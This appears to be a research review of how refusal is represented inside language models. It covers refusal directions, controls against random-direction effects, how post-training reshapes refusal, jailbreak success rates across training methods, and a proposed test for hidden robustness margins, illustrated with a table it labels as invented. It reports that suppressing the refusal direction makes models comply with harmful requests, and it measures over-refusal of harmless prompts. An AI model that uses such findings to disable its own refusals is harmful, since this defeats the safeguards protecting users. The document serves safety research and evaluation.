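At each layer, a language model represents text as a list of thousands of numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across those numbers. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in a range of chat models depended largely on a single direction. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made them comply with harmful ones. Later researchers found that refusal can involve several independent directions. The 2024 result showed that the direction controls refusal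 in finished models, but it did not show where the direction came from.

Almost any large change to a model's internal activity can alter its answers, so researchers also have to show that an effect is specific to the direction they found. They usually compare it with the effect of an equally large change in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the one they found, so the change disturbs the model without targeting the same pattern.

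*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) shows why the size of the change matters. It tested whether strengthening the refusal direction would make a small Gemma model decline questions it had previously answered wrongly. With a change about a third as large as the model's normal activity, the model declined 30% of these questions, compared with 3–7% for two random directions. With a change nearly as large as the normal activity, the refusal direction reached 40%, but a random direction reached as much as 20%. Up to half of the larger effect could therefore come from disturbing the model in general. Internal experiments can also have a ceiling. The study could not reach a clear result for a Llama model because that model already declined 97.5% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, which left only 12 wrong answers to test.

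Other studies use different controls. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), random directions made no clear difference to how often a model declined to answer, though the study ran this control only once. In *EmoRSS* (2026), strengthening and reversing the refusal direction changed refusal more than random directions did. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), which studied refusals on politically sensitive subjects, also tested directions for sentiment and formality. These are stricter controls than random directions because they correspond to something the model represents.

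*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examined a different behaviour, models giving in to users. As a negative control, it removed a direction that had already failed its checks. A change in behaviour would have meant that the method was disturbing the model generally instead of removing a specific mechanism. The study also ran both arms through the same modified software and switched on the intervention in only one, so the software itself could not cause a difference between them.

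### Refusal before and after training

To learn what training did to the refusal direction, researchers also have to look for it in the base model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with its finished assistant and with another assistant that had received only supervised training. A direction that distinguishes true statements from false ones was very similar in all three models, but the base model's refusal direction had little in common with those in the two assistants.

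The researchers then added refusal directions from different models to the finished assistant and sent it 100 harmless requests. It refused all of them with its own direction added, 98% with the direction from the other assistant, and only 8% with the direction from the base model. The base model's direction may have had less effect because it was weaker, since the researchers added each direction at its original strength. But a difference in strength would not explain why removing the base model's direction from the finished assistant left nearly all of its refusals of harmful requests in place.

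Du and colleagues conclude that later training changes the refusal direction, and that the base model's direction has limited effect afterwards. The supervised assistant only partly fits this conclusion, because the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of the harmless requests. Transferring the direction from an assistant to its base model works better, as Kissane and colleagues had found. One possible explanation for these results is that the base model can already turn a certain pattern into a refusal, and training teaches it to produce this pattern in response to harmful requests.

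*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) also suggests that refusal training builds on what a model already has. In its experiments, models learned two simple copying tasks and were then trained to refuse one of them. Models that used the same internal components for both tasks tended to refuse the other task too. The effect of refusal training could therefore depend on how earlier training had organised the model.

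In the Llama comparison, the finished assistant refused 98% of harmful requests and the base model refused 21%, which is enough to show that training made a difference without looking inside the models. The internal tests help explain how but, like any comparison with a base model, they can't separate the effect of the safety data from that of the rest of the later training.

### Three kinds of training on the same base models

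Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested whether the training method affects how a model refuses. They trained three base models in three ways: supervised training on example responses, supervised training on responses that include reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, which compares preferred and rejected answers. Each cell below gives the share of 2,000 jailbreak prompts that succeeded, then the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts that the model refused.

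| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Supervised | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

The base models fail often enough for an improvement to be measurable. Supervised training did little for Llama except make it refuse far more harmless prompts. Training Gemma with reasoning is a better example of a real safety gain, because the jailbreak success rate fell by about 20 points while over-refusal hardly changed.

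Nguyen and colleagues tested which components each trained model relied on by replacing a component's activity on a harmful prompt with its activity on a harmless one. They then measured how far the model's preference shifted from refusing to complying. A score of 1 means the replacement switched the preference completely, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative score means the component had been working against refusal.

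In Llama, the component with the largest effect after supervised training was an attention head (score −0.33), which moves information between words. After training with reasoning, it was a feed-forward block (0.90), which processes each position in the text separately. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several feed-forward blocks. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks dominated after all three kinds of training, so the mechanism also depended on the base model. In Gemma, supervised training and ORPO left many components with similar positive scores, between 0.24 and 0.47. When refusal is spread across many components, they can compensate for one another, so changing them one at a time may show little effect.

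These tests go beyond correlation, but the researchers ran them only on the trained models. The trained versions of Llama started from the same base model and ended up relying on different components, so at least some of the training must have changed which components mattered. We can't tell which components the base model already relied on. The researchers suggest that the early layers inherited their role in refusal from pretraining, which could be checked by running the same tests on the base models.

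The training data differed between methods, although the paper says that only the training objective varied. ORPO used a separate set of 11,179 prompts, while the two supervised methods used 20,000. The reasoning method also added text written by another model. The data may therefore explain some of the differences between the methods. The researchers resampled prompts to check how stable the component scores were, but this doesn't show whether a second training run would produce the same mechanism. Even two runs of one finished model gave different results on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

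The study also strengthened the refusal direction in the trained models. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, this lowered jailbreak success from 36.0% to 17.2%, while accuracy on a knowledge test stayed at about 43%. In the supervised Qwen model, jailbreak success fell from 32.8% to 5.6%, but accuracy also fell from 59% to 30%, so the drop in jailbreak success could partly reflect damage to the model. A control using a random direction of the same size would help to show how much, but the study didn't report one for either model.

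### Hidden margin

Training can make a model's refusals harder to disrupt without changing its ordinary outputs. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score is above zero. On the same harmful prompt, the untreated model scores 1 and the treated model scores 3, so both refuse, and their outputs don't reveal the treated model's larger margin. A jailbreak that lowers the score by 2 brings the untreated model to −1 and the treated model to 1, so only the untreated model complies.

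Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) give evidence of such a margin in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They trained six copies of a partly pretrained OLMo model on another 500 million tokens each, about 1% of the amount already used to train the model. One copy was trained on ordinary web text and another on safety text, which included harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them. The other four were trained on differently filtered web text, discussions of values and norms, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. All six then received the same assistant training, including examples of refusal.

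After the assistant training, the web and safety copies scored within about a point of each other on refusals, general ability and instruction following, and the safety copy was not ahead. The researchers then trained both on the same general preference data. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. The gap between these drops was largest on a set of unsafe prompts from XSTest, where the rate fell by 51.9 points in the web copy and 35.7 in the safety copy. The other four copies gained little or no protection over the web copy, so specialised text in general doesn't explain the result.

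The order of the text also mattered. When two copies of a model were trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders, only the copy trained on the safety text last gained the protection. The effect also appeared in a Pythia model and after reinforcement learning on a math task. But it almost disappeared when the safety text was a tiny fraction of the earlier pretraining, so it may not occur in a model pretrained on trillions of tokens.

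The main experiment used three seeds for the assistant and preference training, but did not vary the seed for the extra pretraining. Chang and colleagues found that pretraining runs can differ considerably by chance, so chance could account for part of the 8.2-point advantage. The four other copies and the second model family make it less likely that chance accounts for all of it.

Some findings about models' internals suggest where a margin might come from. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* measures how varied the openings of the refusals in a training set are, by dividing 1 by the share that begin with the most common first word. In experiments on a small OLMo model, more varied openings went with refusals that depended less on a single direction in the model's activations and were harder to suppress. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) used a training method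 meant to produce several refusal directions. In each of three trained models, four to six directions could individually make the model refuse more than 20% of harmless requests. This suggests that the models have backup refusal directions, but a tester would need to look for the same directions in the untreated models before crediting the training.

### Testing for a margin

To confirm a hidden margin, testers can disturb the treated, sham-trained and untreated models in the same ways and compare how quickly their harm rates rise. They could use jailbreaks of increasing difficulty, further training on ordinary data, or random changes to the models' internal activity. They should choose the disturbances in advance and check that harmless requests still get useful answers. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

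| Disturbance | Untreated | Sham-trained | Treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Mild jailbreaks | 6% | 6% | 1% |
| Hard jailbreaks | 40% | 39% | 12% |
| Further ordinary training | 25% | 24% | 8% |

The first row alone would suggest that the training did nothing. The other rows would show that it made refusals more robust, and the similar results for the untreated and sham-trained models would mean that the safety content was responsible. The disturbances tested should resemble those the model will face in use. A margin against further training matters a great deal when customers can train the model themselves, but if attackers can only send prompts, a margin against random internal changes has little value.

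If harm rises equally fast in all three models under every disturbance, the tester should conclude that the training changed the model but that there is no evidence the change makes it safer, even if the treated model has a much stronger refusal direction. With enough trials, an equivalence test could show that any benefit is negligible for the disturbances tested. A different disturbance might still reveal a margin, but a developer who claims this should say which one, because otherwise no result could count against the claim.
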